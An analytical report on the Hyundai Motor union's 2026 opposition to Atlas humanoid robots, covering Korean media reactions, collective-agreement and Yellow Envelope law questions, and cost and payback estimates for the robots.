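The government's main practical step was to set up regular talks. On 11 February the labour ministry and the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, the metal workers' umbrella organisation, launched a monthly consultative body. *Labor, gov't launch consultative body as concerns rise over AI* (Jung, 2026) reports that the ministry had started a similar one with the other large union federation two days earlier and planned a third with the employers' federation for 24 February. The vice labour minister, Kwon Chang-jun, said the ministry would use the new body to gather workers' views and reflect them in policy on AI and industrial change.

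Jung connects the launch with public unease over AI, including Hyundai's plans for Atlas, but calling it a response to the letter would overstate the link, because its agenda covered labour issues in general. The ministry also planned to meet unions and employers separately, so this arrangement would not bring Hyundai and its union together.

The confederation wanted more than consultation, and its vice president, Lee Yang-soo, argued that the government should take on responsibilities "beyond the level of individual enterprises". There is a good case for this, because most workers whom AI might displace have no strong union like the one that can at least make Hyundai listen, and they would gain nothing from an agreement in Ulsan. Official figures published on the day of the launch showed 98,000 fewer people employed in professional, scientific and technical services than a year before, the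 largest fall since the current classification began in 2013. A ministry official said that AI could be one factor in slower hiring there. Total employment still rose by 108,000.

Other parts of government had prepared little. Lee Hyo-sang reported on 1 February that the presidential AI strategy committee had a group on social questions, which was discussing retraining but studying very few occupations. One committee member doubted that retraining would be enough, since AI might take over the new jobs while people were still training for them. The national council for talks between unions, employers and government had published a paper on AI and work in November 2025, but it consisted of twelve unanswered questions because the three sides had not yet held talks on them.

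The president more readily supported Hyundai's robot business. On 27 February he attended the signing of an agreement for the group to invest in robotics, hydrogen and an "AI city" at Saemangeum, on Korea's west coast. He praised the group for "a very bold decision" and promised more active government support, according to The Financial News' *President Lee Thanks Hyundai Motor's Bold Decision, Vows 'More Aggressive Government Support'* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) puts the investment at 9 trillion won. The investment would bring some of the robot industry to Korea, which answers a small part of the complaint that Hyundai was building its future in America, but the agreement did not promise more car production at the Ulsan plants.

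## How Korean media judged the union

Like President Lee, some readers of Korean news stories about the letter compared the union to the machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. Lee Hyo-sang reported on 1 February in Weekly Kyunghyang, the sister magazine of the daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, that they had written "21st-century Luddites" in the comments. Others wanted Hyundai to replace everyone with robots and sell its cars for less, or revived the old insult "aristocratic union", aimed at members who earn far more than most Koreans. Some blamed the union for a fall in Hyundai's share price that began right after the letter, but the shares had risen so steeply before then that they could easily have fallen anyway.

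Neither Lee Hyo-sang nor the other main commentators cited an opinion poll on the letter, so it's hard to say how many Koreans agreed with them.

The first news reports mostly presented the two sides together. On 22 January, The Asia Business Daily quoted the union's comparison of wages and robot costs at length, then remarks Hyundai vice chairman Jang Jaehoon had made at CES. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026), by Lee Min-hyung, gave both of the union's complaints and Hyundai's position that robots would do dangerous and repetitive work.

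The Korea Times followed with an editorial on 23 January, which the blog Famous quotes reproduced, perhaps not word for word, as *Balancing between tech and labor* (2026). The editorial asked both sides to give up the militant battles of the past, adopt the new technology and go on creating jobs. It pointed out that Hyundai had announced no plan to use Atlas in Korea, a fact many later writers omitted. But it offered no advice on what to do if the robots did reduce the number of jobs, which was what worried the union.

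### The case against the union

The fullest criticism of the union came from Sarah Chea in Korea JoongAng Daily on 27 January. The newspaper ran her article as a news report, but she argued that a "hard-line labor union" could stall Hyundai while its rivals moved ahead.

Her main example was Tesla, which was trying out its humanoid, Optimus, on logistics work at its Texas factory and building a production line there for a million robots a year. Tesla has no company-wide union, so its chief executive, Elon Musk, could introduce the robots without negotiating. In China, the robot maker UBTech had sent its Walker S1 to train at a BYD car factory as early as 2024. It had since placed dozens of robots at plants run by Geely, Volkswagen and Audi, and had more than 500 advance orders.

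The argument is strongest if humanoids improve mainly through practice on real production lines. A company that starts early would then have better robots later, so Hyundai would lose by keeping Atlas out of Ulsan, even if the first robots there were slow and clumsy.

But the union hadn't delayed anything by the time Chea wrote. Hyundai had chosen to start in 2028 in Georgia, where the union has no members, and Atlas had been on trial at that plant since November. The headline's claim that Atlas "can't even cross Hyundai's plant" was wrong about the one plant where Hyundai had said it would use the robot. Some rivals were also not as far ahead as the headline suggested, since Optimus was still on trial and the Walker S1 had gone to BYD for training. If Hyundai was behind in January 2026, it was because of the robot's state of development and the company's own timetable.

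In *After Atlas*, a Financial News column published on 10 February, Choi Jin-suk (2026) predicted instead that if Korean labour rules keep Atlas off the line, factories will move to countries that allow it. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026), published nine days later by a Washington think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, reached much the same conclusion. Growth in Korean labour productivity had fallen from over 3% a year in the early 2000s to around 1%, while China installed more industrial robots in 2023 than the rest of the world combined. ITIF argued that under that pressure, slower adoption doesn't save Korean jobs in the long run.

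However, ITIF's own figures suggest that strong unions don't necessarily keep robots out. Korea had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the highest density in the world, and it reached that level while Hyundai's union was striking in most years. Those robots were largely conventional machines, which threaten fewer assembly jobs than a humanoid might, so the union could still be more of an obstacle this time.

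ITIF also thought that fears of job losses went beyond the data. It cited an OECD analysis that found no clear evidence of AI reducing overall employment in Korea. The biggest recent losses were in construction, which lost roughly 125,000 to 140,000 jobs in 2025 as investment fell. This is a fair reply to claims that AI has already caused mass unemployment, but the union's letter was a forecast about a robot that no Korean car plant was yet using, and employment figures for 2025 can't test that forecast.

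The history in Choi's column supports the union more than the column's conclusion does. Choi's first case is the framework knitters near Nottingham who destroyed about 60 stocking frames in March 1811. Their leaders were skilled workers without union rights, who broke machines to gain bargaining power over wages and poor-quality goods. The British government made machine-breaking punishable by death and sent in troops, and the unrest went on for six years. The second case is General Motors, which installed the first industrial robot in 1961. Few workers objected while jobs were plentiful and robots broke down often, but by the mid-1970s robots had taken over the company's welding lines and the union was striking fiercely. Choi blames GM's later decline on its product strategy and, above all, its labour relations.

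Choi concluded that "no union has ever defeated technology." That may be right, but in his own account the British government made the conflict worse by refusing to compromise, and robots didn't rescue a carmaker that got on badly with its workers. Both cases are reasons for Hyundai to negotiate early. Choi called for retraining, redeployment and new kinds of jobs, but didn't propose giving unions a say in how companies use robots.

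### Did European unions let the robots in?

Chea also wrote that European companies with strong unions had brought in humanoids without significant obstacles from those unions. If that is true, the Hyundai union would look unusually obstructive. But her most detailed example was BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW is German, but its American plant doesn't show how European unions responded. In 2023 the American car workers' union, the UAW, still counted BMW among the non-union carmakers it hoped to organise.

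The Spartanburg trial was also narrower than it first appears from Chea's figures. The Figure 02 robot was there for 11 months and contributed to 30,000 BMW X3s, but it handled only about three parts per car. At the reported ten hours a day, its total running time would fill 125 working days, a little over half of the working days in that period.

BMW used humanoid robots at Spartanburg before it brought them to Germany, as BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) confirms. Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, a company press release of 27 February, announced BMW's first use of them in German production, at its Leipzig plant. BMW had tested them there in December 2025 and planned a pilot from the summer of 2026. So when Chea's article appeared, BMW had barely begun to find out how German employees would react.

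Managers at BMW's Leipzig plant made a promise that Hyundai had not. According to stol.it's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion*, plant head Petra Peterhänsel said that employees need not worry about losing jobs to humanoids and would take on other tasks in the plant. The concern was real because the robots were being tried on work that people had been doing, such as scanning car bodies for faults. But this was management's account, and we don't know from it what the employees' representatives thought or had agreed to.

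Chea's other European example was Mercedes-Benz, which was testing Apollo, a humanoid from the American firm Apptronik, at its plant in Kecskemét, Hungary. Axios had reported on 5 January that Mercedes, which owns a stake in Apptronik, was testing the robots in a couple of German factories, so there may have been several sites. Chea didn't say whether anyone had consulted worker representatives at Kecskemét. Even if they didn't object, a small test that replaces nobody gives them little reason to. The UBTech robots at Volkswagen and Audi plants are also a weak comparison, because those plants were most likely in China.

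Another possible reason for the lack of conflict in Germany is that employees there already have a say. They elect works councils, which can't call strikes but have a legal right of co-determination over equipment that can monitor staff. A robot covered in cameras could well fall under that rule. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, by Ranft and Wannöffel, is an annotated model for a company-level agreement on AI, with advice on procedure and wording. Its publisher is a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, so German worker representatives evidently want negotiated rules too. A say over monitoring is much less than the veto the Hyundai union claimed over every robot. But if German plants introduce humanoids peacefully under such agreements, they will be an example of the union's approach working.

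Chea ended her discussion of Europe with advice from Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics. Bieller said that, with unions as strong as Korea's, it was "good to have them on board" and to make them understand that automation supports their members. She said Germany has strong unions and supports robots. The federation has an interest in promoting robots, since its members include robot makers and their national trade associations. The newspaper inserted "of humanoids" into her remark that Germany understands the benefits, so she may have meant robots in general, which German factories have used for decades.

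Her advice is nonetheless more sympathetic to the union than the rest of the article, because it makes the company responsible for winning workers over. HRD also reports the federation's view that close cooperation with employees is crucial if they are to accept robots. Neither statement calls for employees to be able to refuse them.

### The case for taking the union seriously

In Weekly Kyunghyang, Lee Hyo-sang asked whether Korean society was ready for Atlas. Lee noted that investors, hostile readers and the union all pictured robots entering factories and replacing people. Lee countered with the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument in *Power and Progress* that societies choose whether a few people or many gain from a new technology, and that a vision everyone shares can trap them. If Acemoglu is right, the effect of Atlas on jobs depends partly on what people negotiate, and it makes sense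 for a union to ask for negotiations before the robots arrive.

Several experts in the article thought Korea was bad at listening to such requests. Lee Kwang-seok, a professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, said the country's strong faith in technology came from state-led investment during its industrialisation. As a result, he said, people dismiss opposing arguments as "mere obstructionism" even when they contain something worth hearing. Kim Byung-kwon, who heads the Green Transition Institute, blamed the conflict on the public bodies that should have built a consensus on AI beforehand. Kim expected similar disputes to reach offices and the arts.

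The article's evidence is weaker than its argument. It contrasts a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was highly likely to automate one in four American and European jobs with a 2025 ILO report that expected a similar share of workers to see their jobs change but mostly not disappear. Both concern generative AI such as chatbots, so they are weak evidence about a robot that lifts car parts. The article's other evidence comes mainly from call centres, where 54.2% of surveyed customers were dissatisfied with AI and 87.5% preferred a human agent. Car buyers never meet the people who assemble their cars, so they have no such reason to want humans on the assembly line, and some of the hostile commenters clearly preferred a lower price. The article also did not answer Chea's point about competition.

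Labour scholars took a position between the two. In The Korea Times' *'Yellow envelope law' meets age of robot workers* (2026), an analysis by Jung Min-ho on 27 January, two professors at Korea University's labour research institute agreed that opposing automation outright was neither realistic nor desirable. One of them, Ahn Jong-ki, expected robots and AI to replace workers on a large scale and faster than most people thought. He suspected that Hyundai could have introduced the robots before 2028 and chose that date to "test the waters" with unions and the public. That seems doubtful, because Boston Dynamics had only just begun building the product version of Atlas.

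The other, Lee Jong-sun, warned employers against thinking only about cost. He said tens of thousands of young Koreans couldn't find decent work, and manufacturing still offered some of the best stable jobs. This is a better argument for protecting jobs at Hyundai than the interests of current members, who are well paid and have a union to defend them. But it could also be used against the union, because an agreement that guaranteed every current job while Hyundai stopped hiring would satisfy many members without helping young people who are looking for work. Lee Sang-heon of the ILO similarly said that paying workers to do nothing would eventually eliminate jobs for the next generation.

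The Korean Metal Workers' Union, the Hyundai union's parent, complained in January about the Luddite label, but its head later gave critics some grounds for using it. In an interview that The Korea Times published on 20 April, Park, a former Hyundai production worker, said that if companies insisted on pushing robots through, people might have to ask whether a "Luddite-style movement" was just what was needed. Park, too, attached a condition, objecting to management bringing in robots "without any serious effort at negotiating with the union".

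### What the coverage left out

Most of the longer articles about the letter left out the complaint about the Georgia plant, which made up half of it, although early news reports had covered that complaint.

| Article | Date (2026) | Kind | Mentions the demand for an agreement | Mentions the Georgia complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Korea Times (Lee Min-hyung) | 22 January | News report | Yes | Yes |
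| The Korea Times, copied by Famous quotes | 23 January | Editorial | Yes | Yes |
| Korea JoongAng Daily (Sarah Chea) | 27 January | News report | Only indirectly | No |
| The Korea Times (Jung Min-ho) | 27 January | Analysis | Yes | No |
| Weekly Kyunghyang (Lee Hyo-sang) | 1 February | Feature | Yes | No |
| Financial News (Choi Jin-suk) | 10 February | Column | Yes | No |

The omission made the union seem to object only to a machine and not to have considered the warning about factories moving abroad. The union had claimed on 22 January that production was already moving to Georgia, before any Korean plant had rejected a humanoid robot. US tariffs gave Hyundai a reason to build there whatever the union decided about Atlas. A reader who knew this might still think a veto unwise, but would be less likely to believe that dropping it would keep the work in Ulsan.

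By the summer some commentators were also leaving out the union's condition. Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor's Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, a reporter's column from June, quotes the union as calling robots "absolutely unacceptable", without mentioning an agreement. The columnist predicted that strikes would no longer be able to stop Hyundai's lines by 2036, because each strike would give management another reason to automate. The columnist therefore advised the union to offer a "grand compromise" on robots and jobs for future generations while it still had some power, and management to plan for the workers whom robots displace. This advice is sensible, but it is also a good argument for the January letter's demand for an agreement before the first robot arrives.

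## Whether the union could refuse the robots under its contract and Korean law

Korean law doesn't give unions a veto over new machines, but a company can grant one by contract. A union can also lawfully strike over how new machines affect its members' jobs. The Hyundai union's power to keep Atlas out therefore depended on the wording of its collective agreement, and on whether it demanded a ban on the robots or protection from their effects.

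### Consent and consultation in the contract

A clause on new technology can bind a company tightly or hardly at all. The difference shows when the two sides can't agree.

| What the clause requires | What the company must do | What happens in a deadlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Tell the union about the plan | The company goes ahead |
| Consultation (*hyeobui*) | Explain the plan and discuss it seriously | The company can go ahead over the union's objections |
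| Joint decision (*hapui*) | Get the union's agreement | The plan waits, unless the clause provides a way to break the tie |

The letter's phrase "without labour-management agreement" refers to a joint decision by the union and the company. But the main reports on the letter don't quote the collective agreement's clauses on new technology, new models, moving work or overseas production, or give the clause numbers, so it is unclear whether the union was invoking a right it already had or demanding a new one.

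Later negotiations suggest that the union had no undisputed veto. Its parent body said in January that it had asked for discussions under the collective agreement, so the union side evidently thought the contract covered robots in some way. But in July, according to Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'* ("Hyundai Motor labour and management's 'future pact'", 2026), the two sides were close to a special agreement covering the adoption of AI, the running of electric vehicle plants, in-house batteries and hydrogen fuel cells. The headline uses the word *hyeobui* (consultation). A union that could already block new technology would have had less reason to negotiate for a right to discuss it, although the pact also covered business plans that an older clause might not have included. The August settlement included a joint response to new technology, according to Kwon and Hwang's *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용* ("Building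 a robot factory, yet hiring 500 production workers", 2026).

In practice, Hyundai has often sought the union's consent to changes in its Korean plants. In 2020 it introduced a production method called One-Kit, which simplified assembly and was expected to need fewer workers. Woo and Kim's *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* attributes the change above all to the union's consent. At the time, the union prioritised reassignment and shrinking the workforce through natural attrition over higher wages. This is the closest precedent for Atlas, and it suggests the union will accept a labour-saving method if nobody is dismissed.

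Hyundai and the union also agreed in 2026 on rebuilding Ulsan's Plant 1, where demolition is due to start in September 2027. According to Herald Business, the workers get priority for places at the electric vehicle factory and a right to return after the rebuilding. The two sides left compensation for the 40-month shutdown to later talks, and some union members complained that the deal was worse than Kia's.

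Agreement isn't guaranteed, though. *Hyundai Motor seeks to cut Ulsan transmission output by 45%* (Jung, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Hyundai wanted to cut transmission production at Ulsan from 360,000 units a year to 200,000 and give work to its affiliate Hyundai Transys. The union opposed this, and Herald Business reported that Hyundai was discussing the plan in its "employment stability committee". These cases show that Hyundai is used to negotiating over staffing, but they don't prove that it has a legal duty to get consent, because a company may also negotiate to avoid a strike.

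If the contract requires a joint decision on new technology, Hyundai can't avoid the clause by calling robots a management matter. According to Money Today's *Government* (2026), the vice labour minister, Kwon Chang-jun, said in September that agreements on matters essential to management can be valid if both sides made them voluntarily.

### What the Yellow Envelope law changed

When the union published its letter in January, the older version of the trade union act was still in force. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of that version defines an industrial dispute as a disagreement over "the determination of terms and conditions of employment", such as wages, hours, welfare and dismissal. A dispute over buying robots doesn't obviously fit that definition, though one over moving workers to other jobs because of the robots fits much better.

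The definition matters because a strike needs a lawful purpose as well as mediation and a ballot. The older act barred employers from claiming damages for industrial action that complied with it, and exempted justifiable union activity from criminal punishment. A union that struck for an unlawful purpose risked losing both protections. Violence and destruction were never justifiable, so breaking the robots would have been a crime.

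The National Assembly passed an amendment on 24 August 2025. Koreans call it the Yellow Envelope law, after a campaign in which people sent donations in yellow envelopes to car workers who owed damages for a strike. It took effect on 10 March 2026, almost seven weeks after the letter. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in a client note on the final decree and guidelines, lists three additions to the definition of a dispute:

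- disagreements over business decisions that affect working conditions;
- disagreements over decisions about workers' status;
- an employer's clear violation of a collective agreement.

Read literally, the first addition covers humanoid robots, since a machine that takes over assembly work affects the working conditions of the people who did it. The old definition concerned the setting of terms. Under the third addition, a union can also strike because an employer has clearly broken terms it had already accepted, but only terms on wages and benefits, working hours and leave, discipline and dismissal, or safety and accident relief. If Hyundai's contract requires a joint decision on new technology and the company installs robots without one, that breach alone doesn't fall under the third addition.

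The amendment also reduced the financial risk of striking. Yoon & Yang's *National Assembly Passes "Yellow Envelope Act"* (2025) says it significantly limits liability for damages from unlawful strikes. According to a Korean-language bulletin from the same law firm, an employer may not use a damages claim to threaten a union's existence or obstruct its activities. Unions owe nothing for damage they unavoidably caused while resisting an employer's unlawful act. If individual members are liable, the amount each owes must reflect that person's role in the union, participation, wages and part in the damage.

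Even with these limits, Hyundai could sue for damages if the union stopped the Ulsan lines purely to keep robots out and a court found that purpose unlawful. But an ordinary member who followed the strike call should owe much less than a leader who organised it.

### The ministry's line between a decision and its effects

In guidelines issued in February 2026, the labour ministry interpreted the amendment more narrowly than its wording might suggest. Under the guidelines, a union can't demand bargaining over a business decision whose effects on workers are still abstract or potential. Once layoffs or transfers from a restructuring are "objectively expected", it can demand bargaining over job security and related conditions.

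In a further guideline of 3 September, the ministry wrote that companies need not bargain over the decision to introduce AI or other new technology, or over a union's opposition to that decision, according to Money Today. Once a staffing plan is under way, the union can bargain over transfers, job security, working hours, and safety measures for changed ways of working, according to a note on the guideline by Shin & Kim (2026). A public announcement, an internal notice or papers for a labour–management council can be evidence that a plan exists.

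The form of the union's demand therefore matters a great deal. When it said "not a single robot", the union was challenging the decision to bring in robots at all. *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reported that by the summer the union was asking for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". According to Herald Business, it also insisted that Hyundai must not use AI to replace workers. The guarantee is much closer to what the ministry accepts as a bargaining subject, though Hyundai could still object that it had no staffing plan for Atlas in Korea to bargain over.

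The Korea Employers Federation thought even this went too far. In Financial News' *KEF* (2026), it argues that transfers caused by new plants or new technology should not count as labour disputes either, because strikes over them could disrupt large investments. That is a real risk for a company that has already bought the machines. But transfers are the most likely early effect of robots at Hyundai, so the union would gain very little from the amendment under the federation's rule.

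Sarangbang, a Korean human rights group, objected from the other side that the ministry's draft of the first guidelines narrowed the range of disputes and so undermined the amendment. After the September guideline, the loudest union complaints were instead about bonuses tied to profits. Financial News' *Mandatory Bargaining Over 'n% Performance Bonuses' Not Allowed* (2026) reported repercussions throughout the labour movement from the ministry's view that companies needn't bargain over them. The Hyundai union had demanded such a bonus that summer, equal to 30% of net profit.

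Yang Ju-yeol (2026), a lawyer at Shin & Kim, doubts that the ministry's distinction can work. In a July article, Yang asks whether a company can decide to expand a factory or sell a division without first settling what will happen to the staff. Yang gives the example of a company whose union wanted to bargain over a large regional investment after 84% of members surveyed opposed it. The ministry replied that the investment itself was not a subject for bargaining.

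Yang's objection seems even stronger for robots. Much of the financial case for buying a robot is the labour it saves, so a company that has done the calculation must have some idea how many fewer people it will need at that station. It could delay bargaining by not writing the staffing plan down. But there is a practical reason for the ministry's approach. Almost any equipment purchase affects someone's work, and a company could hardly run a car plant if it had to bargain over each one.

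The guideline is also only the ministry's interpretation. Shin & Kim advise employers not to refuse talks merely because a demand conflicts with it, since refusing to bargain without good reason is an unfair labour practice, and the labour commissions and courts have not yet settled when an employer may refuse. The firm suspects the guideline may only delay strikes, because a decision to restructure usually leads to transfers eventually.

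### Ten robots at Ulsan

If Hyundai announced that it would test ten Atlas robots on parts sorting at Ulsan and said nothing about staff, it wouldn't have to bargain under the September guideline over whether to hold the test. It would still have to follow whatever procedure the collective agreement sets. A separate Korean law requires larger workplaces to have a labour–management council and to consult there on new machinery, but that consultation wouldn't let the union stop the test.

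At this stage, safety is probably the best subject for the union to raise. Atlas is heavy and strong, so members working near it would have good reason to ask about barriers, emergency stops and who would be responsible for an accident. Hyundai might reply that it has no concrete staffing plan and that the robots will work in a fenced area. The union could still ask for a voluntary agreement on the test, as it can on any subject, but Hyundai could decline.

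If an internal notice showed that robots would take over ten workstations, each staffed by one person on each of two daily shifts, about 20 people would have to move. Their transfers, hours and job security would be proper subjects for bargaining, and Hyundai would risk an unfair labour practice case if it refused to discuss them.

If the talks fail, the union can seek mediation and hold a strike ballot. Its position then depends on what it is asking for:

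- If it demands that Hyundai remove the robots, the labour commission may issue administrative guidance because the subject is outside mandatory bargaining. A strike mainly for this purpose could be unlawful.
- If it demands that the 20 workers keep their pay and get suitable jobs, it has a much stronger case for a lawful strike.
- If it demands that Hyundai move nobody without the union's consent, the answer is uncertain. This is a demand about transfers, but it could stop the test as effectively as a ban. Yang uses a very similar demand to show how hard it is to apply the ministry's distinction.

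If the contract requires a joint decision on new technology, the union could also accuse Hyundai of breaking it by starting the test. Hyundai would probably reply that a trial of ten machines doesn't yet amount to introducing a technology. Even if the union were right, the breach wouldn't be a ground for a strike under the amendment unless Hyundai had also clearly violated a clause on one of the listed matters, such as safety. Asia Economy's *Yellow Envelope Act*, written shortly before the amendment took effect, lists the meaning of "clear violation" and when layoffs are "objectively expected" among the unresolved questions.

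The amendment also extended the definition of an employer to companies with substantial control over the working conditions of people they don't directly employ. Yang reports that labour commissions have since told most client companies in such cases to bargain with subcontractors' workers, at least over issues such as safety and the working environment. If a subcontractor's staff sort the parts that Atlas is to handle, Hyundai might have to negotiate with their union too.

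The Hyundai union could also wait for the yearly wage talks and raise the issue of robots there. Because the main purpose of a strike matters under the guideline, a strike mainly about base pay would be easier to defend legally than one about robots alone, and it would put the same pressure on Hyundai to make concessions on both. In June 2026 the union secured the right to strike over a combination of pay and robot demands. So Hyundai could probably start the test lawfully without the union's consent, but it would be unwise to expand it without a deal on staffing.

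### Why the same rules may not reach Georgia

The Metaplant's workers are covered by American labour law. The Hyundai union doesn't represent them and can't call a strike in Georgia. If ten robots start work there, no union member in Ulsan changes jobs, hours or duties as a direct result, so the union would find it hard to show the concrete effect on working conditions that the Korean ministry requires.

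The union has a better claim when production leaves Korea. Under the September guideline, Hyundai needn't bargain over the decision to build or move a factory, but it may have to bargain over the resulting transfers and shift changes. If Hyundai moves production of the Palisade hybrid from Ulsan to the United States, the union could therefore demand other work for the Ulsan workers who build it, whether humans or robots assemble the car in America.

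The collective agreement might give the union more than this. A clause on overseas production could require Hyundai Motor, as the employer in Korea, to consult the union or get its consent before moving a model abroad. Even a strong clause would protect only the amount of work in Ulsan. It would not limit the number of robots in Georgia unless it also covered how the overseas plant operated.

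## What the robots would cost and how many jobs they could affect

On 18 May 2026, Hyundai Motor Group told investors in Boston that it would use more than 25,000 Atlas robots at Hyundai and Kia plants. In January, Boston Dynamics had said only "tens of thousands". The group didn't say how many would go to Korea.

### The plan for 25,000 robots

The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants* attributes the figure to Kim Heung-soo, an executive vice president. The group wanted to secure internal buyers before selling Atlas to anyone else. In its slides for the event, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) called this "captive demand" and linked it to parts sequencing and assembly, but did not say how many robots would do each.

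Kia's chief executive, Song Ho-sung, gave a partial timetable at a separate roadshow on the same day as the investor session, which did not include a detailed one. Atlas would start at the Metaplant in 2028 and at Kia's Georgia plant in 2029, the business site The Investor reported. Choi Ran (2026), in *현대차그룹, 철강부터 로봇까지* ("Hyundai Motor Group, from steel to robots"), put Hyundai's Alabama plant between the two in the sequence. All three plants are in the United States.

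It is very unlikely that all 25,000 robots would be at work by 2028, because the factory that is to build them would only open that year. Some articles nevertheless took the group to mean this. The factory's planned output of 30,000 robots a year also includes other models. In April the group's chairman said it would make up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung*. The two dates are consistent if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full output. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, wrote only that the 25,000 robots would be placed over "the next few years".

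The slides described Korea as a "Flexible & Adaptive Hub" in the robot business but named no Korean car plant that would use Atlas. In July, Huxiu reported that there was still no date for using Atlas in Korean plants.

The group published no price for Atlas either. The Asia Business Daily's report on the event put the production cost at $140,000 per robot, falling to $30,000 once production passes 50,000 units. The Investor called these figures industry estimates. One of the slides gives an average payback period of two years, but that is for Boston Dynamics' existing customers, who use its other robots.

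The cost of $30,000 is a long way off, because the group's own 25,000 robots would take production only halfway to 50,000. The other orders would have to come from outside customers or, later, from within the group. One possible customer is the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which will start testing Atlas in 2027, according to *현대차 아틀라스, 반도체 공장 간다* ("Hyundai's Atlas goes to a chip plant"; Kwon, 2026). Reaching $30,000 also depends heavily on Hyundai Mobis, which is to make the actuators, the motorised joints that account for about 60% of the cost of a humanoid. Mobis was due to begin making prototypes only in November 2026, according to *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스* ("Atlas, bound for a US plant in 2028"; Ham, 2026).

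### The letter's comparison of wages and upkeep

In January, the union compared a robot's upkeep with the pay of three workers. It assumed an average salary of 100 million won, so staffing a job 24 hours a day would cost 300 million won a year, according to the Korean text quoted by Kim Yoon-hee of ZDNet Korea. The Asia Business Daily's English version includes the three salaries but omits the 24 hours, which makes the union seem to claim that one robot does the work of three people on an ordinary shift.

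Even in the original, the figure of three workers is too high for Hyundai's Korean plants. They run two eight-hour shifts a day, as Huxiu explained in August, so a robot there could replace at most two workers. Running the robot overnight as well would add production but wouldn't replace anyone, because nobody works on the line then.

The union also gave no purchase price, which is by far the largest cost of the robot. The origin of the upkeep figure in several reports, 14 million won a year, is uncertain. The Korea Times gave it as an upper estimate without naming a source, while heise attributed it to the union. It isn't in the passage that Kim Yoon-hee quotes.

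### How soon a robot would pay for itself

A rough estimate of the payback time needs only a few inputs, but Hyundai has confirmed none of them. The least certain is the robot's working life. *$5.07 an Hour*, from the blog Live in the Future, assumes five years, which is a guess because no factory has yet used the robot long enough to wear it out.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
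| Price of one Atlas | 200 million won (about $130,000) | Financial-sector estimate in The Asia Business Daily |
| Upkeep | 14 million won a year | The Korea Times, source not named |
| Labour cost | 100 million won per worker a year | The union's letter, quoted by Kim Yoon-hee |
| Hours run | 16 a day, in two shifts | Huxiu |
| Working life | 5 years | Live in the Future |

If a robot priced at 200 million won replaces two workers, it saves 200 million won a year in wages and costs 14 million won a year to maintain. The net saving of 186 million won a year recovers its price in about 13 months.

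A robot that works at half a person's speed gets through only one worker's job in two shifts. The saving then falls to 86 million won a year, and the payback time rises to 28 months. The same formula gives the other cases:

| How the robot works | Workers replaced | Yearly saving (million won) | Payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three shifts at full speed (the letter's case) | 3 | 286 | 8 months |
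| Two shifts at full speed | 2 | 186 | 13 months |
| Three shifts at half speed | 1.5 | 136 | 18 months |
| Two shifts at half speed, or one at full speed | 1 | 86 | 28 months |
| One shift at half speed | 0.5 | 36 | 67 months |

In the last case, the robot would wear out before it had paid for itself. According to Huxiu, The Wall Street Journal cited a Korean official research institute's estimate that a robot would cost about $130,000 and pay for itself in roughly two years in ideal conditions. That payback time is closer to the result for one worker replaced than for two, so the institute presumably made a lower estimate than the union of how much work a robot would do, or included costs that the table leaves out.

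In the two-worker case, doubling the upkeep adds only about a month to the payback period. Doubling the price lengthens the payback to 26 months, and halving the robot's output lengthens it to 28. An error in the price therefore matters about as much as an error of the same proportion in output, but output is much harder to predict. Most price estimates are between $130,000 and $140,000. The highest, in another Live in the Future post, is $320,000, about two and a half times as much. A robot could plausibly replace between half a worker and two workers in a Korean plant, and up to three in a plant that runs nonstop.

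On these figures, Atlas would have to do just over half of one worker's yearly job to pay for itself in five years. If it worked two shifts, it could do that at about 27% of human speed. At a price of $30,000, it would need to do less than a quarter of one job. This supports the union's basic point about incentives, even though the union's own calculation overstated the financial case for the robot. A slow robot could still be worth buying if it is reliable and the company actually stops paying a worker's wage.

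The blog's headline figure of $5.07 per hour of robot work depends heavily on how many hours the robot runs. It is based on a $130,000 robot that lasts five years, needs $9,500 a year in upkeep and runs for 7,000 hours a year, or 20 hours a day for 350 days. If the robot ran for two shifts a day on 250 working days, or 4,000 hours a year, the cost would be about $8.90 an hour. If it also worked at half a person's speed, it would cost nearly $18 to do what a person does in an hour, still well below the $32.50 that the blog gives as the hourly cost of a worker in Ulsan.

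All these results leave out some costs. Huxiu notes that Hyundai and Boston Dynamics have not fully disclosed what they would spend on software, training, changes to the line and safety measures. Hyundai would also need people to supervise the robots. If these costs equalled the price of the robot, the two-worker payback would take about 26 months instead of 13.

The calculation also assumes that Hyundai stops paying the replaced workers on the day the robot starts. A worker who moves to another job in the plant is still paid, so Hyundai saves money only if it would otherwise have hired someone for that job. A promise to keep all current staff could delay the payback until enough people retire. This gives Hyundai a financial reason to resist such a promise or to introduce robots gradually.

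### Could 25,000 robots replace the workers at Ulsan?

In July, the Chinese car site Cheshi calculated that 25,000 robots working two shifts would take over about 50,000 jobs (*人形机器人还没上岗，现代3.5万工人先罢工了*, "The humanoids haven't started work, but 35,000 Hyundai workers are already on strike"). Ulsan has about 35,000 workers, so Cheshi concluded that the robots would replace nearly all of them if every robot went to Korean lines.

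Cheshi's multiplication is correct, but it rests on a wrong assumption, because the 25,000 robots are for Hyundai and Kia plants as a whole and the first three plants to receive them are all in the United States. Cheshi also assumed that each robot would work as fast as the two people it replaced, which nobody has shown.

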